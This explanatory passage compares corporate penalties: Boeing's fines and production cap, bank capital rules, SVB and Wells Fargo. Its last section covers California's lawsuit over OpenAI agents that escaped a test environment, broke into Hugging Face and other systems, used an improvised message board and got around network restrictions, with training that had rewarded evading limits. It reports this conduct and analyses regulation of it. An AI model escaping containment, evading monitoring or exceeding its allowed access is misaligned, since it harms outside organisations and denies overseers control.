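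The families' lawyers asked for a fine of almost $25 billion, based on the victims' losses instead of Boeing's gain. O'Connor's 2022 ruling that the crime directly harmed the families supported their argument. Boeing would have had trouble paying such a fine because it was losing money and had more than $50 billion of debt. Prosecutors kept to the figure they believed they could secure.

### The grounding and the production cap

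Boeing lost far more from the grounding than from any fine. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019 to keep passengers safe, not to punish Boeing, and the FAA did not let it return until November 2020. Boeing estimated its direct costs at about $20 billion, around 80 times the 2021 fine. Much of this cost came from the faulty design rather than the concealment, since an honest company would also have had to fix MCAS.

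After the door-plug failure, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft for inspection. It also barred Boeing from increasing production of the 737 MAX until the company had resolved its quality problems (FAA, 2024). The limit was 38 aircraft a month. The FAA fined Boeing $3.1 million, the most the law allowed, for the door plug and hundreds of other violations (FAA, 2025).

A production cap, unlike a fine, costs a company more the longer the defects last. Suppose Boeing would make a profit of $10 million on each extra aircraft. The Oman Observer's *FAA bars Boeing from increasing MAX output but ends partial grounding* gives Boeing's planned production rates, which can be compared with the cap.

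| Period | Planned monthly rate | Aircraft above the cap each month | Profit forgone each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to July 2024 | 42 | 4 | $40 million |
| August 2024 to January 2025 | 47.2 | 9.2 | $92 million |
| February to September 2025 | 52.5 | 14.5 | $145 million |

On these assumptions, even in the first period, three days under the cap cost Boeing more than the $3.1 million fine. Once Boeing has paid a fine, it can't recover any of that money by fixing the next defect, but under the cap it loses more profit with every further month of delay, and the monthly loss rises each time the planned rate does. Over the 20 months, Boeing would forgo about 195 aircraft and almost $2 billion.

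The real cost was much lower. Boeing had set the planned rates as targets for its suppliers and often fell short of them. A strike stopped production for weeks in autumn 2024, and Boeing did not reach 38 aircraft a month until mid-2025. For most of the period, its own factory problems held back production more than the cap did. Boeing can also sell many of the unbuilt aircraft later, because customers already wait years for a new 737 MAX.

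The FAA raised the limit to 42 a month in October 2025 after inspecting the production lines (Yamat and Funk, 2025), and in May 2026 it supported an increase to 47, according to AviationPros. Boeing had still not stabilised production at 47 by October 2026. Its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, now expects to do so in 2027, but says that rework in final assembly has fallen by 40% since the start of 2025, according to the Centre for Aviation's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* (2026). The fall in rework is encouraging, but the figure is Boeing's own, and the FAA's extra inspectors may have contributed to the improvement.

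A cap has drawbacks too. Airlines have to wait longer for new aircraft, and workers at suppliers may lose their jobs. A cap also gives managers a reason to hide defects before an inspection, so it works only if inspectors can find those defects. It has no effect on a company that does not want to grow. The Federal Reserve imposed a similar limit on the bank Wells Fargo in 2018.

The FAA also took away Boeing's authority to certify that each finished aircraft was safe to fly, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) says it returned the authority in full in July 2026 because inspectors had found similar production quality in both sets of weeks for eight months. The test was sensible because the same factory produced the aircraft in both sets of weeks, but its weakness is that Boeing's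 certifiers knew the FAA was comparing them with its own.

### Whether to nationalise Boeing

Some commentators on the American left called for the government to nationalise Boeing after the crashes and again after the door-plug failure. They argued that the company had spent more than $40 billion buying back shares in the years before the grounding instead of spending the money on engineering. They also doubted that customers could discipline it. Boeing and Airbus make almost all large passenger jets, and an airline that ordered a 737 MAX in 2026 would not receive it until the 2030s. The government already pays for much of Boeing's work by buying military aircraft, and would be unlikely to let the company fail.

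This last point suggests that Boeing already has a soft budget constraint, so nationalisation would not create one. But nationalisation would make the FAA responsible for policing a company its own government owned, and Konisky and Teodoro found that regulators fined public plants less often. Foreign regulators might also stop relying on the FAA's approvals. In 2019, they grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did.

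It is also unclear what a state owner would change on the factory floor. Boeing would still need the same mechanics and engineers, and the missing bolts came from poor records and training, which a private company can also fix. Buying Boeing would cost well over $100 billion at recent share prices. In 2024, the machinists' union made the more modest request of a seat on Boeing's board, but did not get one.

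The best argument for nationalisation is that a government cannot credibly threaten to close Boeing. The grounding and the production cap weaken that argument because they show that the FAA had options between closing the company and leaving it alone. It could stop one model, slow one production line or take back one kind of certificate.

### Whether fines and publicity deter

BP and Boeing are only two companies, and nobody can observe how they would have behaved without the penalties. Smaller, more frequent violations provide better evidence. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson et al., 2014), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, pooled studies of how laws, inspections and sanctions affect offending by companies and their managers. It found no reliable deterrent effect from punitive sanctions alone. Offending fell most consistently where authorities combined measures such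 as inspections, penalties and advice. Many of the studies were weak, and they covered offences from fraud to pollution, so the result is poor evidence that fines do nothing.

Some studies of a single industry have found that fines have large effects. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one additional water pollution fine against an American pulp and paper mill cut violations across the state's mills by about two-thirds in the following year. Almost all of the reduction came from other mills, which had learned that the regulator was willing to fine. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. If the same holds for aviation, a $3.1 million fine may deter violations by Boeing's suppliers more than by Boeing itself.

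Publicity can have a similar effect. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Matthew Johnson (2020) studied a rule under which America's workplace-safety agency issued a press release whenever it proposed a penalty above a cutoff, usually $40,000. A company facing a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one facing $39,000, but only the first gets a press release. Johnson therefore compared workplaces near companies just above the cutoff with workplaces near companies just below it. After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within 5 km committed 73% fewer violations. The agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same reduction.

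*When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) found that after a local newspaper closed, violations at nearby facilities of listed companies rose by 1.1% and their penalties rose by 15%. Local news matters most for violations that nobody would otherwise hear about. Press releases would have added little to the publicity BP and Boeing already had, but publishing inspection results before an accident might have added more.

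Inspections also reduce harm directly. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) studied a programme that chose some American workplaces for inspection at random, which makes the comparison unusually reliable. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. They estimated that the inspection agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose which workplaces to inspect.

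Some evidence also supports raising penalties on repeat offenders. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) examined how the Environmental Protection Agency treats plants that break clean air rules, with much higher fines for those it has classed as high-priority violators. Using a model fitted to the plants' behaviour, the study estimated that pollution damage would be 164% higher if the agency stopped escalating while keeping fines constant. The estimate depends on the model, since nobody has observed the agency without escalation. Prosecutors did not raise Boeing's fine after it breached its first agreement. It paid $243.6 million in 2025, the same as in 2021.

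These studies measure injuries, missed inspections and routine pollution, which happen often enough for researchers to count. A company with a hundred minor violations a year can see its fines fall as it improves. A fatal design flaw may appear once in decades, and the managers who caused it may have retired by then. The findings therefore apply best to the everyday failures that come before a disaster, such as missing bolts or late repairs, which inspectors can find and regulators can fine within months.

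## Banks: from leniency to takeover by rule

In 1991 Congress set a rule for when regulators must take over a bank, which no American law did for BP or Boeing. Regulators must take control soon after a bank's capital falls to a set level, with few exceptions. Capital, or equity, is what a bank's assets are worth beyond what it owes. Congress acted because regulators had spent much of the 1980s letting insolvent savings institutions stay open.

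### The savings institutions that stayed open

American savings and loan associations, known as thrifts, took deposits and lent mainly to home buyers at fixed rates. When interest rates rose sharply in the late 1970s and early 1980s, many thrifts had to pay depositors more than they earned on old mortgages. Governments responded leniently, letting thrifts make riskier kinds of loans and use accounting methods that made their capital look larger, as Curry and Shibut explain in *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*. In some years, governments also cut the resources for examining thrifts.

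By the end of 1986, 441 thrifts were insolvent on their own books, and another 533 had tangible capital of no more than 2% of their assets. Together they held 47% of the industry's assets. Their federal insurer had to cover the insured deposits of any thrift it closed, but it was also insolvent and did not have the money. A 1987 law let it raise more through bonds, but this had brought in only $8.2 billion by August 1989.

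The owners of an insolvent thrift had a reason to gamble. Suppose a thrift owes depositors $105 million and has assets worth $100 million. If the regulator closes it, the insurer loses $5 million and the owners get nothing. If it stays open, the owners can put $20 million into a property venture with an even chance of earning $10 million or losing it all. The venture loses $5 million on average, but if it succeeds, the owners have a thrift worth $5 million, and if it fails, they still get nothing. The insurer's expected loss rises from $5 million to $12.5 million. Depositors had little reason to object, because the government insured their savings.

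From 1986 to 1995 the authorities closed or otherwise dealt with 1,043 thrifts. Curry and Shibut put the total cost at $152.9 billion, of which taxpayers paid $123.8 billion and the thrift industry $29.1 billion. For thrifts that failed from 1989 onwards, the official cost estimate started at $50 billion and reached $100–160 billion by June 1991. The actual cost was $82.7 billion. William Seidman, who ran the clean-up, wrote that officials faced "having to admit that we made a big mistake". Guriev writes that officials are reluctant to give up on a failing state company for the same reason, because they would have to admit a mistake.

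The amount the delay added is harder to estimate. Curry and Shibut list the delay among ten causes but do not estimate its share. The insurer's deficit was $6.3 billion at the end of 1986 and $75 billion two years later, according to an auditors' figure in *Closing Troubled Financial Institutions* (1990), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. Some of that increase came from new losses, and some from old losses that thrifts' outdated and unreliable reports had hidden.

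Delay very likely raised the cost of closing failed thrifts, but comparing early closures with late ones does not show by how much either. The thrifts that the old insurer dealt with cost about 50 cents per dollar of assets, and those that its successor took over from 1989 cost about 21 cents. Delay is very unlikely to have made thrifts cheaper to close. More probably, the worst ones failed first and the recovering property market of the 1990s lowered the cost of closing the rest.

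### Prompt corrective action

The 1991 reform, called prompt corrective action, ties what regulators must do to how much capital a bank has left. Regulators measure that capital with several ratios. The leverage ratio is the bank's core capital divided by its total assets. Risk-based ratios divide capital by assets weighted for risk, so a government bond counts for much less than a business loan. A bank drops to a lower category if it misses the required minimum on any one ratio.

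The table's thresholds come from *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022) by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. The table also lists the main restrictions from the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*. It omits two other risk-based ratios that cover narrower kinds of capital.

| Category | Leverage ratio | Total risk-based ratio | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|---|
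| Well capitalised | At least 5% | At least 10% | No dividend that would leave the bank undercapitalised |
| Adequately capitalised | At least 4% | At least 8% | The same |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | Below 8% | No dividends; a plan to restore capital, usually within 45 days; no growth in assets or new lines of business without an approved plan |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Below 6% | No executive bonuses without approval; the regulator must also act, for example by ordering a share sale or dismissing directors |
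| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | Not used | No payments on the lowest-ranking debt after 60 days; a receiver, normally within 90 days |

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets and owes $95 billion, so its equity is $5 billion. For simplicity, assume its risk-weighted assets stay at $50 billion and all its equity counts as both core capital and tangible equity. Each loss reduces its assets and equity by the same amount.

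| Equity | Total assets | Equity as a share of assets | Risk-based ratio | Category and the tests that decide it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5.0 billion | $100.0 billion | 5.0% | 10.0% | Well capitalised: just passes both tests |
| $4.2 billion | $99.2 billion | 4.2% | 8.4% | Adequately capitalised: below 5% leverage and 10% risk-based |
| $3.5 billion | $98.5 billion | 3.6% | 7.0% | Undercapitalised: below 4% leverage and 8% risk-based |
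| $2.7 billion | $97.7 billion | 2.8% | 5.4% | Significantly undercapitalised: below 3% leverage and 6% risk-based |
| $1.8 billion | $96.8 billion | 1.9% | 3.6% | Critically undercapitalised: tangible equity below 2% |

The 90 days start when the bank's equity falls to about $1.94 billion. Within that time, the regulator must appoint a receiver, or a conservator to run the bank and try to save it. The regulator can do something else only if the FDIC agrees and the regulator records its reasons, and that decision lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator renews it. If the bank's equity is still below the limit on average in the quarter that begins 270 days after it first fell that low, the regulator must appoint a receiver. The only exception is for a bank that is solvent, following its plan, profitable or moving toward profit, and reducing its bad loans, and whose failure the heads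 of the regulator and the FDIC both certify they do not expect.

Officials can therefore still be lenient, but they must formally take responsibility for the decision. If a failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, an inspector general must also review how the regulator supervised the bank. The public can read most of the report on request.

The 2% floor is meant to let regulators act while the owners still have something to lose. But in the example, the bank becomes insolvent if its assets lose only another 1.9% of their value, whereas the thrifts closed from 1989 onwards cost 21% of their assets. The rule limits losses only if the bank's assets are worth roughly what it reports.

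### How to take over a bank in a weekend

A duty to seize a company is of little use unless someone can run it the next day. The FDIC is a permanent agency with staff who specialise in this work and an insurance fund financed by banks' premiums. In a typical failure, the regulator closes the bank on a Friday and appoints the FDIC as receiver. The FDIC sells the deposits and many of the loans to another bank, which reopens the branches on Monday. If no buyer is ready, the FDIC can move the business into a temporary "bridge" bank.

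Large banks also have to write plans for their own failure that identify which parts must keep working and how to separate them. Shareholders bear losses first and usually get nothing. Managers and shareholders therefore cannot count on a rescue just because the public needs the service, which weakens the soft budget constraint that Kornai described.

Britain's special administration of Railtrack also kept the service going, but it took a year, and the only bidder was one the government had paid to prepare. Banks are easier to transfer than a railway, which has only one set of tracks. Thousands of banks do similar work, so there are usually buyers, and deposits can move between them as computer entries.

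### Silicon Valley Bank

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in March 2023 tested both the takeover rule and the system for carrying it out. SVB served technology start-ups and their investors, and put much of their money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, those bonds lost value. On 8 March 2023 the bank's parent announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital.

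The next day customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion, a quarter of all deposits, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). Insurance covers only $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and about 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured, so customers had reason to hurry. On Friday morning, with another $100 billion of withdrawals expected, California's bank regulator closed SVB and appointed the FDIC as receiver.

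SVB reported $15.5 billion of capital at the end of 2022, about 7% of its assets. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* gives the main risk-based capital ratio of SVB's parent company as 12%, compared with 10% for similar banks. At those levels, the prompt corrective action rules did not require regulators to act.

The capital looked healthy because of how banks value bonds. A bank that says it will hold a bond until the borrower repays it can keep recording the bond at roughly what it paid. SVB's group held about $91 billion of such bonds, with an average duration of 6.2 years, which means they lose roughly 6.2% of their value when interest rates rise by one percentage point. Each point therefore cost SVB about $5.6 billion, and a rise of 2.75 points would have wiped out its reported capital. The Federal Reserve raised its rate by more than four points in 2022, though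 long-term rates, which matter more for these bonds, rose by less.

The Congressional Research Service's *Banks’ Unrealized Losses, Part 2* recalculated banks' capital after deducting losses on bonds that they might sell before repayment. SVB did not stand out even after this partial correction, because 85% of its losses were on bonds it had promised to keep, which the calculation left out.

The supervisors, who could look beyond the capital ratios, were also late. By June 2022 a surveillance team at the Federal Reserve had warned about losses on such bonds and identified SVB as one of the banks with the largest losses. Examiners nevertheless scheduled their review of SVB's interest-rate risk for May 2023, and the bank failed that March. Its official rating for access to cash was still "satisfactory" when it failed. Private analysts did no better. On 1 March 2023, 12 of the 24 who covered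 the company's shares recommended buying them and one recommended selling.

Kupiec (2023), an economist, told a Senate committee that the Federal Reserve had shown a "lack of zeal" in enforcing prompt corrective action. But SVB was still classed as well capitalised, so the capital rules gave the Federal Reserve nothing to enforce. It could have declared SVB's practices unsafe, but that would have moved the bank down only one category, to adequately capitalised. Rosengren and Comati, in *Failure of SVB Oversight*, identify a more general problem, which is that American supervisors act aggressively once a bank's risks have turned into losses, but not when it first takes those risks. A bank's capital may not fall until years after the decisions that ruined it.

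The takeover went only partly to plan. SVB had filed a plan for its own failure in 2022, but the FDIC had not found a buyer by Sunday. That day the government guaranteed every deposit, including those above the insurance limit (MUFG, *A Closer Look at Silicon Valley Bank*, 2023). Payrolls went through on Monday. The guarantee did not cover shareholders, but it gave large depositors at other banks less reason to check whether their banks were safe. In May the FDIC estimated its loss at $16.1 billion, about 8% of SVB's assets.

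A rule could use earlier signs of trouble. SVB's group grew by 271% in the three years to the end of 2021, while the whole industry grew by 29%, and its share of uninsured deposits was more than double that of similar banks. A rule based on these signs would also catch some fast-growing banks that would have survived, so the signs are weak grounds for a seizure. Limiting growth is easier to justify, because a regulator can lift a mistaken limit.

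### Wells Fargo's asset cap

The Federal Reserve limited Wells Fargo's growth in 2018 for misconduct rather than financial weakness. Employees had opened accounts that customers had not asked for. In 2016, federal regulators and the Los Angeles city attorney fined the bank $185 million over roughly 1.5 million accounts, according to The WBK Firm's *The Federal Reserve Imposes Limits on a National Bank's Growth*. The bank was solvent throughout, so prompt corrective action did not apply.

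Under the order of 2 February 2018, Wells Fargo's total assets, averaged over two quarters, could not exceed their level at the end of 2017, which was about $2 trillion. The bank also agreed to replace four directors that year, the Federal Reserve (2018) announced. To get the cap lifted, it had to do three things:

- submit plans within 60 days for stronger oversight by its board and better control of risk
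- carry out the plans once the Federal Reserve had approved them
- pass a review by outside experts, to the Federal Reserve's satisfaction

The order set a deadline of 30 September 2018 for the outside review, but the cap lasted until June 2025. Wells Fargo then had to pass a second review of whether its changes were effective. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the whole order in March 2026. The translated Reuters report *La Fed met fin à la mesure d'exécution imposée à Wells Fargo* (Schroeder, 2026) describes the cap as the first of its kind.

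Wells Fargo expected the cap to reduce its 2018 profit by $300–400 million, according to Oil & Gas 360. The cap probably cost the bank much more in later years. If the bank would otherwise have grown by 3% a year and earned 1% on the extra assets, it would have lost about $300 million in the first year, in line with its forecast, and about $4.2 billion in the seventh. The total would be nearly $16 billion, more than 80 times the 2016 fine. The growth assumption may be low, since the industry's assets grew by 29% between 2018 and 2021.

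The limit on Wells Fargo's assets, like Boeing's production cap, cost the company more the longer it took to fix its problems. It was more effective than Boeing's cap because banks report their assets every quarter and Wells Fargo had customers ready to deposit more. Existing customers kept their accounts, so the regulator could keep the limit in place for years without interrupting service.

The evidence that the cap reformed the bank comes mostly from the regulator that imposed it. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, credited "focused management leadership, strong board oversight, and strict supervision", according to Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). A letter from House Financial Services Committee Democrats lists other penalties against the bank, including a $35 million fine for failing to act in investment clients' best interest. The conditions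 for lifting the cap also depended heavily on judgement, because "effective" oversight has no agreed measure. The bank therefore could not know when the cap would end, although vague conditions may have made it harder to satisfy the regulator with paperwork.

### Why physical danger is harder to measure

Capital is a useful trigger because a bank fails when it runs out of money, and capital measures, however imperfectly, how much it can afford to lose. Examiners can also check the bank's figures against outside records, such as borrowers' accounts and the market prices of many bonds. By contrast, nobody outside Chubu Electric and its contractor had a copy of the earthquake simulations that Chubu discarded.

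Bank failures are also common enough to show regulators roughly where to set a threshold, but serious industrial accidents are too rare for that. Suppose a law required a takeover of any plant with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year. A plant exactly at the limit has a 99% chance of going ten years without one, and a plant ten times as dangerous still has a 90% chance, so a clean record is almost no help in telling them apart. Engineers can estimate the risk in other ways, but at Davis-Besse the regulator estimated it at 6 in 1,000 only after workers had found the hole.

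A safety law can instead use grounds that inspectors can count or establish, such as overdue repairs, missed inspections and false records. In banking, the FDIC can appoint itself receiver if a bank conceals its records, refuses an inspection or wilfully breaks a regulator's order, provided that the appointment is necessary to reduce the risk to the insurance fund. These grounds do not depend on the value of the bank's assets, so they can apply to a bank whose accounts look sound. But the FDIC is not required to act on them, and it calls self-appointment a "seldom-used remedy". TEPCO and FirstEnergy both misled their inspectors, so a similar ground in nuclear law would have covered them. An automatic takeover in such cases would be excessive, because a company could lose its independence over one employee's dishonesty. An automatic suspension or outside inspector would be easier to justify.

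## OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack: the penalties that exist for AI developers

American regulators must take over a failing bank, but nobody has a similar duty or power over frontier AI developers. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. California responded by suing under general laws against nuisance and unfair business practices. American states have also passed laws specifically for AI developers, but the maximum fine for a violation is less than half an hour of OpenAI's revenue.

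### The attack and the warnings before it

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps with little human direction. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, with some of their usual safeguards reduced, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, the agents got around the controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had not released.

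The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI learned from Hugging Face only days later that it had lost control of them, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

OpenAI described earlier warnings in a technical report in August. An internal team had seen agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission about a month before 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts that a security monitoring tool raised an alert on that date, but the staff on call decided the test did not have to stop. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner. It also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around restrictions, which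 may have made the behaviour more likely.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A review limited to that week can explain how the agents worked together, but not why staff let the test continue after the alert in June.

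OpenAI later dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that one of them had been OpenAI's contact with METR and Redwood. The company said the three had mishandled sensitive information. Whether or not the company is right, other employees may now be more cautious about what they tell outside evaluators.

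### Other incidents and OpenAI's pauses

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI kept finding cases of its own. One of its agents had hacked an Australian government portal for health statistics in June, and others had interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the US Census Bureau. Duball reports that OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations by 30 September.

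OpenAI paused some of its work on new models in August. It paused again in September, after an agent in a training run got past its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The second pause covered all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

A pause can hurt a developer far more than a fine because it delays every model that depends on the paused work. But OpenAI chose when to start this pause and would also decide when the safeguards were good enough to end it. On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards and approval from an independent third party, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026).

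The motion quotes OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, who had told the UN Security Council that the company should not train models without an extremely strong case that people could keep them under control. OpenAI replied that it had already paused and that it wanted rules for the whole industry. Another difficulty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, is that the consumer law Florida relies on provides for statewide injunctions, but OpenAI is based in San Francisco.

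### California's lawsuit

California does not face this difficulty. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and issued a subpoena soon after. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation, the company's non-profit arm, and OpenAI Group, its commercial arm, in San Francisco Superior Court.

The first claim is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but actually removed safeguards during tests and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

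The second claim is public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms or endangers a whole community, such as blocking a road or polluting a river. Bonta argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet, and that this danger outweighs the social value of the tests.

OpenAI allegedly told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*. The larger number is OpenAI's own count, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that it does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some of the incidents may have been minor, but Bonta says he cannot tell because OpenAI refused to give his office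 details of them all.

He also accuses the company of obstructing his subpoenas, saying it responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. If these allegations are true, the state depends on OpenAI's own account of its failures, much as Japan's regulator once depended on TEPCO's.

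The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained unfairly, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay civil penalties. The penalties can be up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control once against each of the two named defendants, the maximum total would be only $400,000.

But the court could count violations differently. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted hundreds of thousands of misleading communications as violations and set the penalty at $1,250 for each. OpenAI's penalty could therefore depend more on how many people its safety claims reached than on how many agents escaped.

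The profits are also hard to calculate. OpenAI had not released the research model behind most of the attack, so the state cannot point to sales of it. The state would have to show, for example, that false assurances attracted customers or that weak monitoring saved OpenAI money.

By early December no court had ruled on any of these allegations.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI denies stonewalling the state. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said it had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). He also said it had published its own technical report and a separate independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*). OpenAI says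 the July attack did not affect customer data or interrupt its services. If so, the nuisance claim rests mainly on what such agents might do in future.

Pusateri mainly objects that California has singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI developer has found. Anthropic and Meta have reported similar incidents. This is a good argument for industry-wide rules but a weak defence to the lawsuit, because a practice can be both common and careless, as Judge Alsup thought PG&E's was before the Dixie Fire.

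OpenAI has a better argument about disclosure, although Pusateri did not make it in these statements. The state knows about the 80 incidents because OpenAI counted them and reported the number. If the state treats each admitted incident as a violation, other developers have a reason to look less hard for escaped agents. A California judge could follow Kaplow and Shavell and impose a smaller penalty on a company that reports itself, since $2,500 is a maximum and the law lets the court weigh how serious and wilful the conduct was. But OpenAI would have a stronger claim to a reduction if it had disclosed all the incidents in detail before the state demanded the information.

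The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable", and the alert of 27 June supports him, because OpenAI's staff investigated it and still let the test continue. In OpenAI's defence, a single alert can look much more alarming after an attack than it did at the time. The court would learn more from how many similar alerts staff received and how they usually handled them.

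Bonta brought the case even though California's budget benefits from the AI boom. AI companies in the state attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, and about half of it was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The investment helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Japan's government has a similar conflict of interest over TEPCO, but California's attorney general is elected separately from the governor, who has to balance the budget.

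### What a court order could do that a fine cannot

An abatement order requires a company to remove a hazard, so the judge can specify what the company must do from then on. A $400,000 penalty alone would not stop it from running the same test again the next day. California wants to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and test its models in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. In principle, a judge could also require staff to stop a test after an alert like the one in June, or forbid tests with reduced safeguards until an outside expert has checked the environment. If OpenAI disobeyed, the judge could hold it in contempt.

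The state can act before any harm happens, and without first putting a dollar value on it. This matters because Bonta is most worried about attacks on hospitals and power grids, where money cannot fully make up for the damage.

California courts have used abatement on a large scale before. In 2014 a judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for removing lead paint from homes. An appeals court narrowed the order, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that the state's nuisance law did not cover making and selling lawful products. OpenAI might make a similar argument, but California's complaint is mainly about how the company ran its tests, which is closer to a factory leaking chemicals than to selling a product.

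The judge would still have to know what to order. Judge Alsup found this hard with PG&E's tree clearance, and AI testing changes much faster. OpenAI released a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, between the attack and the lawsuit, so a detailed list of technical measures might be out of date before the trial. An order for "adequate" monitoring would last longer but give OpenAI more room to argue that it had complied. The judge could get round this by appointing an independent monitor to update the details and report back.

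An order that made testing too difficult could also leave the public worse off. Developers run these tests to find out what a model can do before they release it, and if OpenAI couldn't run them, it might release a model without knowing how well it could hack.

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the case could also help by producing a fuller account of what happened, because each side can demand documents and testimony from the other before a trial. The trial of TEPCO's executives produced such an account. Myrow adds that the public may learn little if OpenAI settles before trial.

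An order against OpenAI would not bind its competitors. A few days before California sued, the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI. They asked for a halt to further AI development, according to the Russian trade publication Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*. Such a halt would avoid singling out OpenAI, but the groups would have to persuade a judge to stop four companies whose conduct may have differed greatly.

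### Fines under the new AI laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce the risks of their models. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI in September of breaking SB 53 at least three times. In its framework, published in May, OpenAI committed to rating each new model from one to three on four kinds of risk, including loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of these ratings, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*.

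OpenAI says it is confident that it complied. It assessed the models under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, and says the new document explains how those practices fit the law. The Midas Project replies that the older policy includes no assessment of loss of control. California's lawsuit, filed two months later, makes no separate claim under SB 53.

The dispute shows a weakness in the law. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Forlini. OpenAI can face this accusation because it promised specific ratings. A developer that promised only to "consider" loss of control would be much harder to catch, so the penalty gives companies a reason to promise less.

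SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, but it defines them narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to report many of the 80 incidents.

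New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late to cover events in 2026. It sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Legislators originally passed limits of $10 million and $30 million, but reduced them in a deal with Governor Kathy Hochul.

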